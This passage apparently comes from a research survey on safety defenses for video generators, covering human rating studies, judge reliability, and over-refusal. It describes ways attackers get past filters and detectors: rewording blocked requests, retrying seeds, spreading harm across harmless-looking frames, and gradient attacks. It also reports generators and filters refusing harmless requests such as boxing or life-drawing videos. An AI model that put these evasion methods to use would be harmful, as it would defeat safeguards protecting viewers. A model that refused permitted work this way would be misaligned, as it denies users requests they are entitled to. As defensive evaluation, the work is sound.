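| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% | 0.61 |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% | 0.54 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.07 |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% | 0.10 |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% | 0.20 |

The majority verdict differed between the original and the shuffle for 37 clips, and for 35 of these, viewers blocked only the original. Their ratings separated originals from shuffles with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the judge when used as a detector. This is good evidence that harm can depend on order, and it does not rely on the judge's scores for the shuffled clips.

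The wording of the question makes the single-frame result less convincing. The researchers used the judge's description of the harm, which for most clips was an unsafe action or theme that emerges only from the sequence of frames. Someone who sees a single frame therefore has an obvious reason to answer zero. The wording doesn't explain the low rate for reversed videos as well, because they also show a sequence.

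The judge was much less sensitive to order than the viewers were. It flagged 54% of the shuffled clips, while a majority of viewers blocked 11%.

Among videos in their original order, a majority of viewers blocked 87% of the clips that the judge flagged. Cao and colleagues used this figure to correct their main results. The share of sequence prompts that got a harmful clip past the eight-frame checker fell from 32.7% to 28.5%, and the share that got one past a check of all 97 frames fell from 25.0% to 21.8%.

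This correction is rough. The 87% is based on at most 61 clips, so its margin of error is at least eight points. The corrected rates are for unmodified prompts, but none of the 61 clips came from such a prompt, and most came from a search program. The correction also removes the judge's false alarms but doesn't account for harm the judge missed, because the study had no sample of clips that came from harmful prompts and were rated safe by the judge.

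### An audit of the streaming labels

The audit in the streaming study can measure harm that the automatic judge missed. Cao and colleagues selected 790 chunks: every chunk from 70 complete streams, 150 others that the judge had flagged and 150 that it had passed. Fifty participants labeled the chunks as safe, arguable or harmful without knowing the prompt or the judge's verdict. Each chunk received at least three ratings, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set of streams.

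The participants agreed closely on these decisions, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.864. They agreed somewhat less on the category of harm (0.792), often because they disagreed about whether a chunk was violent or merely disturbing.

| Arguable chunks count as | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | κ with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96.1% | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Safe | 81.4% | 87.1% | 0.744 |

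The judge rarely flagged chunks that people considered plainly safe, but it missed between an eighth and a sixth of the harmful ones. It flagged 38.1% of all chunks. Together, these rates imply that about 36% of chunks were clearly harmful and another 8% were borderline, for a total of about 44%.

Participants in the streaming audit saw six stills from each chunk instead of video, and nothing from earlier chunks. In the Mechanical Turk study, people blocked 59.8% of the test clips when they saw stills and 70.6% when they saw video. The audit may therefore have missed some harm that depends on movement, which would make the judge's recall look better than it was.

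### When one model is both judge and defense

In the streaming study, Qwen2.5-VL is the verifier and also supplies one of the judge's five signals. If a chunk contains a harm that neither Qwen2.5-VL nor the other four signals detect, the verifier lets the chunk through, the judge records no harm, and the defense gets a perfect score.

The overlap is greater in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, where Qwen2.5-VL labeled the clips, guided the prompt search and served as the order-aware detector. Cao and colleagues compared it with another model, InternVL3-8B, and found 81% agreement. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many clips each model flagged, because two models that each flagged a random 10% of clips would agree on 82%.

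For the streaming study, Cao and colleagues recalculated exposure with three other sets of labels. The first came from SafeWatch, which shares no encoder, language model or training data with the judge. The second came from the judge without Qwen2.5-VL, which left only classifiers that examine single frames. This solves the problem for the video model but creates a similar one for the image checker, which uses the same kind of classifiers. The third set was the audit's human labels for the 70 complete streams.

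| Source of labels | No defense | Random checks | Cascade | Video model on every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 46.25 | 37.20 | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| Judge without Qwen2.5-VL | 30.36 | — | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| SafeWatch at its own threshold | 28.84 | 21.92 | 0.66 | — |
| SafeWatch at a lower threshold | 61.29 | 52.70 | 9.85 | — |
| People, 70 streams | 48.6 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The defenses rank in the same order in every row, and the cascade removes 84% to 98% of the harmful frames that viewers would otherwise see. The absolute numbers are much less stable, and undefended exposure is more than twice as high under one set of SafeWatch labels as under the other. This is partly because exposure depends on when harm begins, and SafeWatch and the original judge agreed on the first harmful chunk only about two thirds of the time.

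The audit also tested a second automatic labeler, apparently SafeWatch at the lower threshold. It agreed with people more than the original judge did when arguable chunks counted as harmful (κ of 0.851, compared with 0.732), but less when they counted as safe (0.659, compared with 0.744). Agreement with people therefore does not settle which automatic labels are best.

### Rankings that depend on the judge

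Smaller differences may disappear when a different judge is used. For *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang and colleagues had three AI safety experts rate all 32,592 clips from four generators that produce video with sound. The experts were unanimous on 96% of the clips (Fleiss' κ = 0.933), while three automatic judges were unanimous on only 62%. The table gives the percentage of each generator's clips that the experts and the judges called harmful.

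| Generator | Majority of experts | Majority of judges | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 91.7 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 43.2 | 55.2 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 78.8 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.2 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 46.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 |

The majority of judges underestimated harm by 37 points on LTX-2 but by 12 on Seedance 2.0. The experts rated LTX-2 clearly worse than daVinci-MagiHuman, while two of the three judges ranked them in the opposite order. The judges missed harm that came from picture and sound together, as well as harmful writing and symbols in the frames, so Jiang and colleagues reported the experts' labels.

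A judge could make similar errors when comparing defenses, since each defense changes clips in its own way. A lead of about six points, such as SafeCA's over T2VShield, could disappear if the judge missed more harm in one defense's clips than in the other's.

The experts had trained on shared definitions and received a description of the intended harm for each clip, so the public might agree less closely than they did. Their "safe" label meant only that the clip did not show the intended harm.

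### Who the raters are and what they can watch

The Mechanical Turk participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Attitudes to nudity, political satire and violence differ between countries, so an automatic judge that agrees with these participants may not agree with viewers elsewhere. Cao and colleagues do not report where their 50 streaming participants lived, only that they were independent and not authors of the paper.

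Participants in the Prolific and Mechanical Turk studies knew beforehand that they would see unsafe or harmful content, and they could leave at any time. The people most upset by such material probably declined to take part, so the raters may be more tolerant of it than the general public.

None of the three rating studies includes child sexual abuse material as a category, and researchers generally cannot lawfully show it to recruited raters. A judge's high precision on adult pornography and violence is no evidence that it can recognize child sexual abuse material.

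The samples are also too small to test a judge separately on each kind of harm. The 70 complete streams cover four kinds of harm plus harmless content, an average of 14 streams per group.

More raters would reduce random error but would not remove real disagreement about borderline clips. A majority vote gives a clip the same label whether raters voted two to one or unanimously. A service for children might block every borderline clip, while one for filmmakers might allow most, so each would need to test its judge against a different set of human labels.

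## Attacks designed around a defense, and repeated attempts

Most attack results so far come from prompts written before the defense existed. Few studies of video defenses have tested attackers who adapt to the defense, and those that did found weaker protection than tests with fixed prompts suggest.

### Three tests called "adversarial"

Papers use the word "adversarial" for tests of very different difficulty. The easiest is a transfer test, in which researchers test the new defense on prompts that an attack program produced for another model, usually an image generator. These prompts aren't tailored to the defense, so the test measures only how well the defense handles unfamiliar wording.

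In a search test, the attacker sends prompts to the defended system, or to a copy of it, and uses each result to choose the next prompt. The attacker needs no access to the system's internals, but the test's outcome depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets per target.

In a gradient test, the attacker can also read the internals of the model and the defense and calculate which changes are most likely to produce unsafe output. Users of a hosted service don't normally have this access, but they may be able to recreate it if the service runs an open-weight model with a published defense. In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five ways of suppressing nudity in video.

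The table lists the hardest attack that each defense has faced on video.

| Defense | Hardest attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch, SafeLens | None, only labeled videos | — |
| LA-LQR, T2VShield, SafeCA | Fixed benchmark prompts | 9% to 34% unsafe |
| ConceptGuard | Fixed pairs of images and prompts | 10% unsafe |
| VPA-Guard | Fixed pairs of images and prompts | 42% to 61% not refused |
| TrajShield | Transfer from four attack programs | 6% to 21% of attempts succeeded |
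| REINS | Transfer of 500 prompts | 21% unsafe |
| Latent Variable Defense (LVD) | Transfer of SneakyPrompt prompts | 2% to 8% of unsafe clips missed |
| Cascade for streamed video | Same prompt, up to four attempts | Exposure rose from 2.53 to 8.28 frames |
| Language-model prompt filter | Search, up to eight rewordings | 42% of blocked requests got through |
| Frame-sampled checker | Search, 13 candidate prompts per target | Harmful clips passed for 44% of sequence targets |
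| Order-aware detector | Search | AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52 |
| Five nudity defenses, including SAFREE and CleanVideo | Gradient | 22% to 59% unsafe |

A lower attack success rate doesn't show that a defense is stronger if its test was easier. REINS left 21% of clips unsafe and CleanVideo left 22% to 28%, but only CleanVideo's test gave the attacker access to the internals.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the safe denoiser and Decoupled Safety Control are missing here because their reported measurements cover only images and come from fixed prompts.

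### REINS on borrowed prompts

Kundu and colleagues describe REINS as robust to attack. They tested it on 500 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the collection of adversarial nudity prompts used in the guidance experiments. On the smaller Wan 2.1 model, 42% of clips were safe without a defense and 79% with REINS. They took the steering direction from SafeSora and did not adjust it to the new prompts, so this is reasonable evidence that it still works on unfamiliar wording. Steering did not reduce quality either, since VideoAlign rated the steered clip higher 56.5% of the time for visual quality and 83% for motion.

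However, the prompts seem to be much less effective on the new model. In the image tests by Kim and colleagues, 96% of the images generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts without a defense were unsafe, compared with 58% of the Wan clips. The two studies used different classifiers, but Wan's text encoder may also represent the prompts differently from the image generator's encoder they were tuned to.

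The test also included no search for prompts that remain unsafe after the push. The prompt helps determine the hidden states that REINS changes, so someone searching over prompts has some control over those states, although Kundu and colleagues argue that the attack has none. An attacker could build a copy of the defended system for this search, because Wan's weights are public and calibration takes less than a day on one graphics card.

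The paper compares REINS with a prompt filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, whose safety rate it describes as collapsing under attack. The published numbers show no collapse:

| Prompts | No defense | Prompt filter | REINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SafeSora) | 52% safe | 67% safe | 72% safe |
| Adversarial (MMA-Diffusion) | 42% safe | 61% safe | 79% safe |

The filter raised the safety rate by 15 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 19 on adversarial ones. It removed about a third of the unsafe output in both cases, counting a blocked prompt as safe. The final safety rate was lower on adversarial prompts only because more clips were unsafe to begin with.

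REINS did better than the filter, removing 42% of the unsafe output on ordinary prompts and 64% on adversarial ones. But the adversarial prompts concern nudity, while the ordinary ones, from SafeSora, cover a dozen kinds of harm. REINS may have removed more on the adversarial prompts because nudity is easier to steer away from, not because it is especially good against attacks. The filter was also a weak baseline, since Meta designed it to protect language-model agents from manipulated instructions.

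### Why LVD's score rose under attack

In their 2024 preprint, Pang and colleagues reported that LVD's accuracy on SneakyPrompt prompts was between 0.96 and 0.99 with its best settings. This is as high as its accuracy on ordinary unsafe prompts, or higher. An attack should not make a detector more accurate, and the separate rates show what happened. These are for the 20-step vote at $\lambda=0.6$:

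| Generator | Unsafe clips caught, ordinary → adversarial | Harmless clips passed, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 99% → 98% | 98% → 100% |
| AnimateDiff | 95% → 94% | 88% → 100% |
| VideoCrafter | 94% → 92% | 87% → 100% |

LVD caught slightly fewer unsafe clips under attack, but its accuracy rose because it passed every harmless clip in the second test. Those harmless clips were apparently easier to classify, and the results on them don't show whether LVD can resist an attacker.

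Pang and colleagues first removed the harmless clips that the adversarial prompts had produced, which left 117 to 133 unsafe clips per generator. This makes sense for measuring how many unsafe clips LVD misses, but an attacker's success rate also depends on how often the prompts produce unsafe video, which this measurement leaves out.

Pang and colleagues could have run SneakyPrompt's search against LVD itself, using each stopped clip as feedback, because their threat model includes attackers who optimize prompts using the model's output.

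### Nudity prompts against training-free defenses

Prompts from attacks on image generators can also defeat some defenses for video generators. Liao and colleagues tested several defenses on prompts from one such attack, Ring-A-Bell, and counted a video as a failure if NudeNet found nudity in any frame.

CleanVideo, the paper's own defense, adds small trained modules to the video model. The modules shift hidden states toward a clothed version of the scene when the picture, the denoising step and the prompt together suggest nudity. Of the other defenses, VideoEraser needs no training and changes the text embedding and the noise prediction, while T2VUnlearning trains an adapter to suppress the concept.

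| Defense | Needs training | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 32.7% | 39.9% | 61.6% |
| Negative prompt | No | 29.7% | 39.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | No | 14.8% | 15.8% | 55.3% |
| VideoEraser | No | 9.6% | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | Yes | 5.8% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| CleanVideo | Yes | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.9% |

The negative prompt made almost no difference on any generator. SAFREE removed more than half of the nudity on both CogVideoX models but only a tenth on HunyuanVideo. With ordinary SafeSora prompts, SAFREE reduced HunyuanVideo's nudity rate from 26.8% to 15.2%, so it failed only when HunyuanVideo was given the other prompts. An operator therefore needs to test a defense on the generator it will protect.

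Trained methods did not always outperform training-free ones. On HunyuanVideo, VideoEraser, which needs no training, did slightly better than T2VUnlearning. CleanVideo had an advantage because its training prompts included many indirect references to nudity, and the Ring-A-Bell prompts in this test are also indirect. The SAFREE figures may not represent the original method well, since Liao and colleagues describe SAFREE as suppressing attention, while it mainly changes the text embedding.

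### When the attacker has access to the internals

Liao and colleagues then ran two attacks on the defended CogVideoX-2B, using 100 prompts that produced a lot of nudity in the original model. UnlearnDiffAtk optimizes the prompt to bring back a suppressed concept, and Concept Inversion exploits directions inside the model that represent the concept. Neither attack removed the defense. The table repeats the Ring-A-Bell results for comparison.

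| Defense | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 47% | 61% |
| Negative prompt | 29.7% | 48% | 59% |
| SAFREE | 14.8% | 38% | 47% |
| VideoEraser | 9.6% | 31% | 42% |
| T2VUnlearning | 5.8% | 27% | 33% |
| CleanVideo | 3.5% | 22% | 28% |

These prompts were harder from the start, so it is fairer to compare each defense with the undefended model in the same column. CleanVideo removed 89% of the nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts but only about 54% under the two attacks. SAFREE's reduction fell from 55% to about 20%. Both defenses still helped, but much less than in the transfer test.

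With only 100 prompts, the five-point differences between CleanVideo and T2VUnlearning could be due to chance. The attacks may also be far from the strongest possible, since UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts even without a defense.

The cascade for streamed video has not been tested against a gradient-based attack, but a failed repair method suggests that it would do badly. Its designers tried to repair harmful streams by steering the hidden state, which usually brought the screen's score below the alarm threshold but left most of the harm in the picture. This was not an attack, because a user can influence the hidden state only through the prompt. However, it shows that harmful chunks can score below the threshold, and the screen would never send those to the verifier.

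### A search against the order-aware detector

In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues ran two searches in which a language model proposes prompts, a generator renders them, and the scores determine which prompt to keep. The first search tried to get past the eight-frame checker. For each target, it tried 13 candidate prompts, rendered each with two seeds, and favored clips that the judge found harmful and the checker passed.

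This search got a harmful clip past the checker within four new seeds for 44.2% of the sequence targets. Unmodified benchmark prompts did so for 32.7%, and the difference is not statistically significant with 52 targets. The checker is so easy to get past that an attacker gains little from a deliberate search.

The second search targeted the order-aware detector by favoring clips that stayed harmful when shuffled, and it lowered the detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.52. This AUC measures how well the detector separates a clip from its shuffled version, so at 0.52 the two get about the same score. Both scores could still be high, so a service that blocks high-scoring clips might still stop these, while one that looks for a drop in score after shuffling would not.

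Adding a frame checker makes this attack harder. If a clip is harmful whatever the order of its frames, the harm is often visible in at least one frame, where the checker can catch it. The attacker can get past the checker by spreading the harm over a sequence of harmless-looking frames, but the harm then depends on their order, which the order-aware detector can pick up.

According to Cao and colleagues, the two defenses together held the attacker's success rate near 30%. An attacker can still use the distributed harm described earlier, where each frame is harmless but some combination of them is harmful in any order. Such a clip can pass the frame checker and keep its score when its frames are shuffled. The 30% is only a rough indication, because the paper doesn't report how many targets or attempts this test used, or how often clips were wrongly blocked. Unmodified prompts succeeded at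 about the same rate against the frame checker alone, so the figure doesn't show how much the second defense added.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

The search against the eight-frame checker produced prompts that succeeded on 7.5% of new seeds, averaged over all 123 targets. By this formula, an attacker would succeed 37% of the time with six attempts, 64% with 13 and 79% with 20. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 10% over 20 attempts, a defense would have to let through no more than about 0.5% of attempts.

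Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates the success rate. For unmodified sequence prompts, 12.5% of clips got past the checker, so the formula predicts success on 41% of targets within four seeds. The measured rate was 32.7%. REINS left 21% of adversarial clips unsafe, so the formula predicts that 69% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe clip in five attempts. The real figure would probably be lower, but well above 21%.

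Changing a prompt's wording can help an attacker more than trying a new seed. In the streaming study, Cao and colleagues alternated between two sets of instructions for rewording requests that the prompt filter had blocked. The first set accounted for 138 of the 154 requests that got through, and the second for 16. An attacker who used only the second set would have made little progress, even with many attempts.

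The other defenses still worked on the 154 streams from these reworded requests. Viewers saw an average of 14.93 harmful frames without a defense, 3.69 with an image checker on every frame, 2.59 with the cascade and 1.67 with the video model on every chunk. But the cascade failed on some kinds of harm that started immediately. It removed none of the 6.29 harmful frames of disturbing imagery and reduced exposure to harmful sequences only from 5.79 frames to 5.36.

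Cao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who resubmits the same prompt until a stream runs to the end, making up to four attempts for each of 374 unsafe prompts. Exposure adds up across attempts.

| Defense | Exposure, one attempt | Exposure, up to four attempts | Prompts with a completed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 2.34 | 31.0% |
| Cascade with video model | 2.53 | 8.28 | 34.0% |
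| Cascade with image checker | 8.26 | 21.39 | 51.9% |
| Screen alone | 6.61 | 25.27 | 39.0% |

With the video model as verifier, exposure under the cascade more than tripled. Most of the increase comes from adding up the streams, since four streams with 2.53 harmful frames each would total about 10. Some completed streams still fail for the attacker, because 22% of the unsafe prompts produced no harm even without a defense.

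This attacker only retried the same prompt after a stopped stream. An attacker who changed the prompt after each stop could probably do better, but Cao and colleagues did not test that against the cascade.

A service can limit repeated attempts without improving its detector. If it suspended an account after three blocked clips, an attacker with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt would succeed before suspension about 21% of the time. Suspension helps only if opening a new account is difficult, and every false positive would bring a harmless user closer to it.

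### Testing a prompt on new seeds

Repeated attempts can also distort the success rates that researchers publish. A search program may render many candidates, keep the prompt whose clip did best, and report that same clip. Some of these prompts succeeded because of a lucky seed and would usually fail with another. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, the two seeds used in the search gave different outcomes for 32% of the targets.

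Cao and colleagues found this problem in their own work. Against the eight-frame checker, the search appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time when scored on the seed it had used for selection, compared with 11.7% for unmodified prompts. On four new seeds, the rates were 7.5% and 5.3%. Their remedy is a seed-disjoint test, which runs the search on one set of seeds and measures success on another.

Only part of the drop from 46.7% to 7.5% comes from the choice of seed. The first figure is from an earlier run with 60 targets, and the second is from a run with 123 targets that scored each candidate on two seeds. The rate for unmodified prompts also fell by more than half between the runs, although nobody had selected a seed for them. Comparing the search with unmodified prompts is a better guide to the effect of seed choice. The search appeared four times as successful as unmodified prompts on the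 selection seed, but only 1.4 times as successful on new seeds.

The 46.7% estimates how often a search with 13 candidates finds at least one harmful clip. This rate matters because an attacker can keep such a clip, however lucky the seed was. However, it is not the success rate of the final prompt, and it isn't comparable with the rate for an unmodified prompt that got only one attempt. With 13 independent attempts at 5.3% each, unmodified prompts would succeed about 51% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since 106 of the 123 targets produced no success with unmodified prompts on any of the four new seeds.

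Published attack rates can therefore be too high or too low. Attack papers overstate how reliable a prompt is if they report the clip that the search selected. Cao and colleagues say this could affect a prompt optimizer with reported success rates of 55% to 69%, but they did not rerun it on new seeds. Defense papers that generate one clip per prompt understate the risk from a persistent attacker, who will succeed on more targets than the single-attempt rate suggests. To make rates comparable, a study would need to report the success rate per clip on new seeds, the share of targets on which the attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, and the same two figures for unmodified prompts with the same number of attempts.

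## Measurements of wrongly blocked requests and lost quality

An operator can lower the attack success rate by making a defense stricter, but the service then gets worse for harmless users. This can happen in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Cost | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses a harmless request | A boxing coach gets an error message | False-positive rate |
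| It stops a harmless clip midway | A streamed walk across a bridge ends after two seconds | Interruption rate, the share of harmless streams stopped |
| It silently changes what the user asked for | A request for a church returns a street | Text-video consistency, or an object classifier |
| It lowers quality everywhere | Every clip looks a little worse | VBench scores, preference win rate |

Text-video consistency measures how well a clip matches its prompt. Even good clips score only about 0.25 in the tests below, so the score is mainly useful for comparing clips made from the same prompts. VBench consists of 16 automatic scores, including image quality, smoothness and whether the requested object appears. The REINS study used preference win rates.

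### False alarms when unsafe requests are rare

In its best setting, Latent Variable Defense caught 99% of unsafe MagicTime clips and let through 98% of harmless ones. Suppose a service with 100,000 requests used a detector this accurate.

| Unsafe requests | Unsafe clips flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Harmless clips per unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 1,980 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,998 | 20 |

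If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe requests, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the last column is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,t}$$

If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, catching the last 1% of unsafe clips would only lower the number of harmless clips blocked per unsafe one from 20.2 to 20.0. To get back to two harmless clips per unsafe one, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2%.

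A test needs thousands of harmless clips to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.2%. With 300 clips, a detector with that rate makes 0.6 errors on average, so it will often make none. In the streaming study, Cao and colleagues tested their cascade on 225 harmless streams, and it stopped one (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 2.47%). If 1 stream in 1,000 were unsafe and the cascade stopped every unsafe stream, it might also stop between 1 and 25 harmless streams for each unsafe one.

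False alarms also fall unevenly on users. Someone who makes boxing videos would probably get many more than someone who makes videos of dolphins. If false alarms occurred at random instead, a 2% false-positive rate would give at least one to 64% of users who made 50 harmless requests each.

### How much SAFREE changes a clip

In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how several methods of removing a concept affect clips from CogVideoX-2B. For each of ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a golf ball, they generated clips from prompts that named the object to be removed. Their method, CLEAR, breaks the activations at one layer of the text encoder into many features and subtracts those specific to the object.

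| Method | Frames still showing the object | Text-video consistency | Imaging quality | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 0.2447 | 0.5505 | 0.9774 |
| Negative prompt | 26.9% | 0.2372 | 0.5106 | 0.9761 |
| SAFREE | 14.6% | 0.1924 | 0.4522 | 0.9763 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% | 0.1751 | 0.3907 | 0.9545 |
| CLEAR | 7.1% | 0.1747 | 0.4683 | 0.9778 |

SAFREE removed about three quarters of the objects but reduced consistency by 21% and imaging quality by 18%. The negative prompt reduced quality less but removed far fewer objects. T2VUnlearning removed more objects than SAFREE but reduced imaging quality by 29%.

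Consistency falls partly because the defenses succeed in removing the object. The measure compares each clip with the original prompt, so a clip without the parachute matches "a stunt performer with a parachute" less well, even if the rest of the scene is perfect. Removal may not explain the whole drop, though. SAFREE left gas pumps in 34.7% of frames and CLEAR in 10.6%, yet their consistency scores were almost the same (0.198 and 0.193), so SAFREE may have lost more of the surrounding scene. A cleaner test would compare each clip with the same prompt minus the object. Xie and colleagues already use pairs of prompts like this to train CLEAR.

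Imaging quality doesn't depend on the prompt, so its decline is a clearer sign of damage. Motion smoothness hardly changed with SAFREE, so measuring smoothness alone would have shown almost no loss of quality.

The quality loss depends on the generator and the concept. On Wan2.2-5B, SAFREE lowered imaging quality by 9% and T2VUnlearning by 4%, whereas on CogVideoX-2B T2VUnlearning lowered it more. When SAFREE targeted nudity on CogVideoX-2B, it lowered consistency by only 2% and imaging quality by 4%. It also removed less, with nudity falling from 56.1% to 35.2% of frames.

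A clip can also look good while having little to do with the prompt. When Xie and colleagues raised CLEAR's strength from 10 to 12 on Wan2.2-5B, the share of frames with nudity fell from 11.1% to 3.2%. Consistency with the prompt also fell, from 0.175 to 0.093 (the undefended model scored 0.231), but imaging quality barely changed, from 0.693 to 0.684.

SAFREE also slows generation for all users. In tests by Liao and colleagues, generating the SafeSora clips took 64 minutes with SAFREE and 43 minutes without it. With their own defense, CleanVideo, it took 47 minutes.

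### Damage to unrelated requests

Those quality tests used prompts that asked for the removed concept. A harmless user is more likely to ask for something else, such as a garbage truck when the defense is removing churches. Liao and colleagues tested this case on CogVideoX-2B by removing one object at a time and asking for the others. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test in *T2VUnlearning*. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a classifier recognized the requested object.

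| Method | Liao and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 78.4 |
| Negative prompt | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| SAFREE | 44.5 | 53.5 |
| VideoEraser | 60.1 | — |
| T2VUnlearning | 66.9 | 54.0 |
| CleanVideo | 71.6 | — |

The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, so the columns aren't directly comparable. SAFREE lost about 40% of the objects that nobody had tried to remove in one study, and 32% in the other. T2VUnlearning did better in the rival study than in its designers' own.

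When Liao and colleagues used SAFREE to remove five objects at once, the score for unrelated objects was 77.5%, compared with 79.7% without a defense. Removing five objects should do at least as much damage as removing one, so the 40% loss in the first column may depend on details of the test.

The evidence on HunyuanVideo is even less consistent. Ye and colleagues set SAFREE to suppress nudity and measured how often the generator still produced the harmless objects requested. VBench's object score fell from 88.6 to 48.5, and the generator sometimes produced people instead. Liao and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 96.8 to 92.1. Ye and colleagues had to adapt SAFREE to HunyuanVideo, so the difference may come from the implementation. Subject consistency fell only from 95.5 to 94.9 in Ye and colleagues' test, but it measures whether the main subject stays the same from frame to frame,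 so a video of the wrong subject can still score well.

CleanVideo has the broadest quality test, covering all 16 VBench scores on harmless prompts. On CogVideoX-2B, the scores for flicker and motion hardly changed, but there were small drops in the scores for matching the requested scene (7%), aesthetic quality (6%), imaging quality (6%) and human action (5%).

Stronger removal usually reduces quality more. Raising T2VUnlearning's training strength from 3 to 7 on HunyuanVideo cut the nudity rate from 12.7% to 1.2%, but it also lowered the object score from 87.0 to 73.5. Removal can also degrade the output for requests close to the removed concept. When Ye and colleagues removed one public figure's face from CogVideoX-5B, the other four faces they tested became about a third less similar to the real people, compared with 8% less similar on HunyuanVideo.

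### Refusals in risky domains

Many legitimate requests resemble content that a service wants to block. The prompt filter in the streaming study refused none of the 225 ordinary requests, but it refused 27 of the 130 harmless requests in risky domains (20.8%). The 130 requests included a life drawing class with nudity, a boxing match, and a slaughterhouse line filmed for a report on the food industry.

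The 225 ordinary prompts came from two video benchmarks and a collection of real user prompts, so they were not artificially easy. But they included few difficult cases, because most people ask for everyday scenes. If 5% of a service's harmless requests concerned risky domains, this filter would refuse about 1% of harmless requests overall, even though it would refuse one in five from users such as boxing coaches and art teachers.

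Some of those refusals may have prevented harm, since the automatic judge flagged 31 of the 130 videos generated from these requests (23.8%) as harmful. If the filter's 27 refusals had fallen at random within this group, about six would have stopped a harmful video. At best, all 27 would have, and four harmful videos would still have got through. Even when a refusal prevented harm, the user didn't get the boxing video they wanted, and a better defense might have produced a safe one.

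Among requests that implied something unsafe without naming it, the filter blocked 64% of those that opened with an added harmless scene and 24% of those that didn't. If the same happens with harmless requests, users who describe a scene in more detail could face more refusals.

Some test sets of harmless prompts exclude difficult cases by design. For the wholesome prompts in ConceptGuard's dataset, Ma and colleagues ruled out the harmful content, its synonyms and indirect references to it. A simple word list could pass most of these prompts, so ConceptGuard's good results on them are weak evidence of how it would treat a more difficult harmless request, such as one for a video of a life drawing class.

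### Benchmarks for over-refusal

A better test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides one for image generators, with 4,600 prompts in nine categories. A language model took harmless questions that chatbots might refuse and rewrote them as requests for pictures. It also wrote new prompts about violence and discrimination, then removed any prompts that had become harmful. People checked a sample of the remaining prompts, and in each category they judged more than 92% harmless.

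The researchers then kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. OVERT's refusal rates therefore describe difficult requests, not ordinary traffic. On prompts about individuals' privacy, the results varied enormously:

| Image generator | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an image checker | 0% |
| DALL-E 3, through its programming interface | 7.5% |
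| FLUX1.1 Pro | 14.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 88% |

These models are now old, but the two DALL-E results are still useful because they compare the same image model through two interfaces. It refused almost 12 times as often through ChatGPT, so most of the difference probably came from the service around the model. Testing a model through one interface may therefore not predict what its users experience through another.

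Safer image generators also refused more harmless prompts. The rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this follows from the scoring, which counts refusing a harmful prompt as safe, so a service that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 for language models. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. Across models, the refusal rate was 13.3% for sensitive questions about history and politics, compared with 3.3% for questions about illegal activities. If video services behave similarly, makers of news and educational videos could be among those most affected.

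Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting prompts to avoid needless refusals. The rewrites reduced refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning, so users would have got a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

OVERT leaves out prompts that could produce images resembling harmful ones, because attackers can exploit such prompts. This makes the "harmless" label more reliable, but it excludes some of the hardest cases for a video service, such as an innocent request for a boxing match that could produce a bloody clip.

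Newer image generators still refuse some creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, though one refusal can't establish a rate. The testers got past some of the tested models' refusals by trying again or explaining that the content was fictional. Harmless users therefore retry and reword requests as attackers do, so repeated attempts are not a reliable sign of an attack.

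### Defenses without a test on sensitive requests

Several defenses have no published video results on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones:

| Defense | Harmless material in its designers' video tests |
|---|---|
| REINS | None |
| LA-LQR | None |
| SAFREE | None |
| ConceptGuard's suppression stage | None |
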